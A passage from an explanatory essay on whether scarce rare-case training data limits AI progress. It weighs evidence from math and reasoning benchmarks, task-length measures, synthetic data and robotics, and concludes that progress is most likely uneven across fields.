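The calculation assumes that systems improve only by training on more recorded data, and recent progress in mathematics does not fit that assumption. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the error rate fell from about 95% to 2.4% in fourteen months, an improvement of about 1.6 nines. At Epoch AI's rate, training sets would have grown 4.6-fold in that time. If that growth had been the only cause, the exponent would have been about 2.4, far above the most favourable one in the table. The comparison is rough because the problem set changed, but most of the improvement must have had other causes, presumably including longer reasoning and practice on problems with checkable answers.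 The table may be more realistic for a field without such practice.

### Why "faster than capability" needs a yardstick

Researchers can count data in tokens, miles or images, but capability has no natural unit. A capability index combines many test results on one scale, and its makers choose where the scale starts and how far apart the points are. If an index rises from 140 to 155 in a year while training sets grow 3.7-fold, the index has grown by 11%. If its makers had subtracted 130 from every score, it would have risen from 10 to 25, or by 150%, for the same models.

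Measures with real units also give different growth rates. The 2025 METR paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year, which is slightly slower than training sets have grown. METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose 125-fold in six months, but it can rise by at most another 60% because the maximum is 100%.

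Whether the need for data grows faster than capability therefore depends on how capability is measured. If it is measured in nines of reliability, the need for data grows faster under every power law, because each additional nine multiplies the data required by a fixed factor. If it is measured by the length of task that a model can complete, that length has recently grown faster than training sets. Researchers could test a more specific claim, such as that halving the failure rate on three-hour software tasks takes more than twice as much training data.

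### What can replace recorded examples

The premise that nothing can replace tail data is the weakest of the four, because search, physical simulation and transfer from similar cases can each replace some of it.

Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that generated text can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold at scale, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Generated data are more clearly useful after pretraining, when developers train the model to follow instructions and reason.

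Villalobos and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, partly because newer methods use data more efficiently. They do not know how much of the fall comes from data efficiency, so the estimate does not show whether that efficiency is improving fast enough to offset the shortage.

Each of these substitutes depends on something that may be missing. Search requires a document, simulation requires knowledge of the causes, transfer requires a similar case elsewhere, and practice requires a way to check the result. An unprecedented banking panic may have none of these, so the premise could well be true in that case.

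### A ceiling, a slowdown or uneven progress

People who worry about tail data can draw three different conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

A *ceiling* is a level at which general capability stops improving, however much money and computing power developers use. For there to be one, all four premises must hold across most of what people do. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI at 10%. Since then, progress on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath has weakened the case for a general ceiling, because both tests consist of problems for which the model should have had no recorded solutions. Particular abilities, such as reciting facts that appear on only a few web pages, can still have ceilings.

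A slowdown requires only that each improvement needs more data than the last and that the supply of data stops growing fast enough to keep up. This is quite possible for abilities learned mainly from human text, since training sets cannot keep growing 3.7-fold a year when the web grows by 3%. Whether overall progress slows depends on how much of it now comes from practice, reasoning and better methods. If a shortage of text were the main constraint, gains should shrink first on obscure knowledge and last on mathematics and programming.

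The evidence best fits *uneven progress*, in which AI advances quickly where developers can generate practice material and check results, and slowly where rare cases have to be collected from the real world. In the same year that Astra reached the top of a research mathematics test, Stanford HAI reported that AI agents still failed in roughly a third of attempts and that robots struggled in unstructured environments. Robots can practise in simulators, but that practice helps only as far as the simulator accurately represents slippery floors, torn packaging and stray objects.

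A field with a long tail of rare events does not necessarily lag. Driving is the standard example of a long tail, yet Stanford HAI names automated vehicles as an exception among physical systems, with mass-scale deployment and promising early safety records. Driving companies had large budgets and fleets that could share what they recorded. They could also start in a few cities with good weather and use remote staff to help cars that got stuck. A hospital treating a rare disease has few cases to share and cannot choose easier patients.
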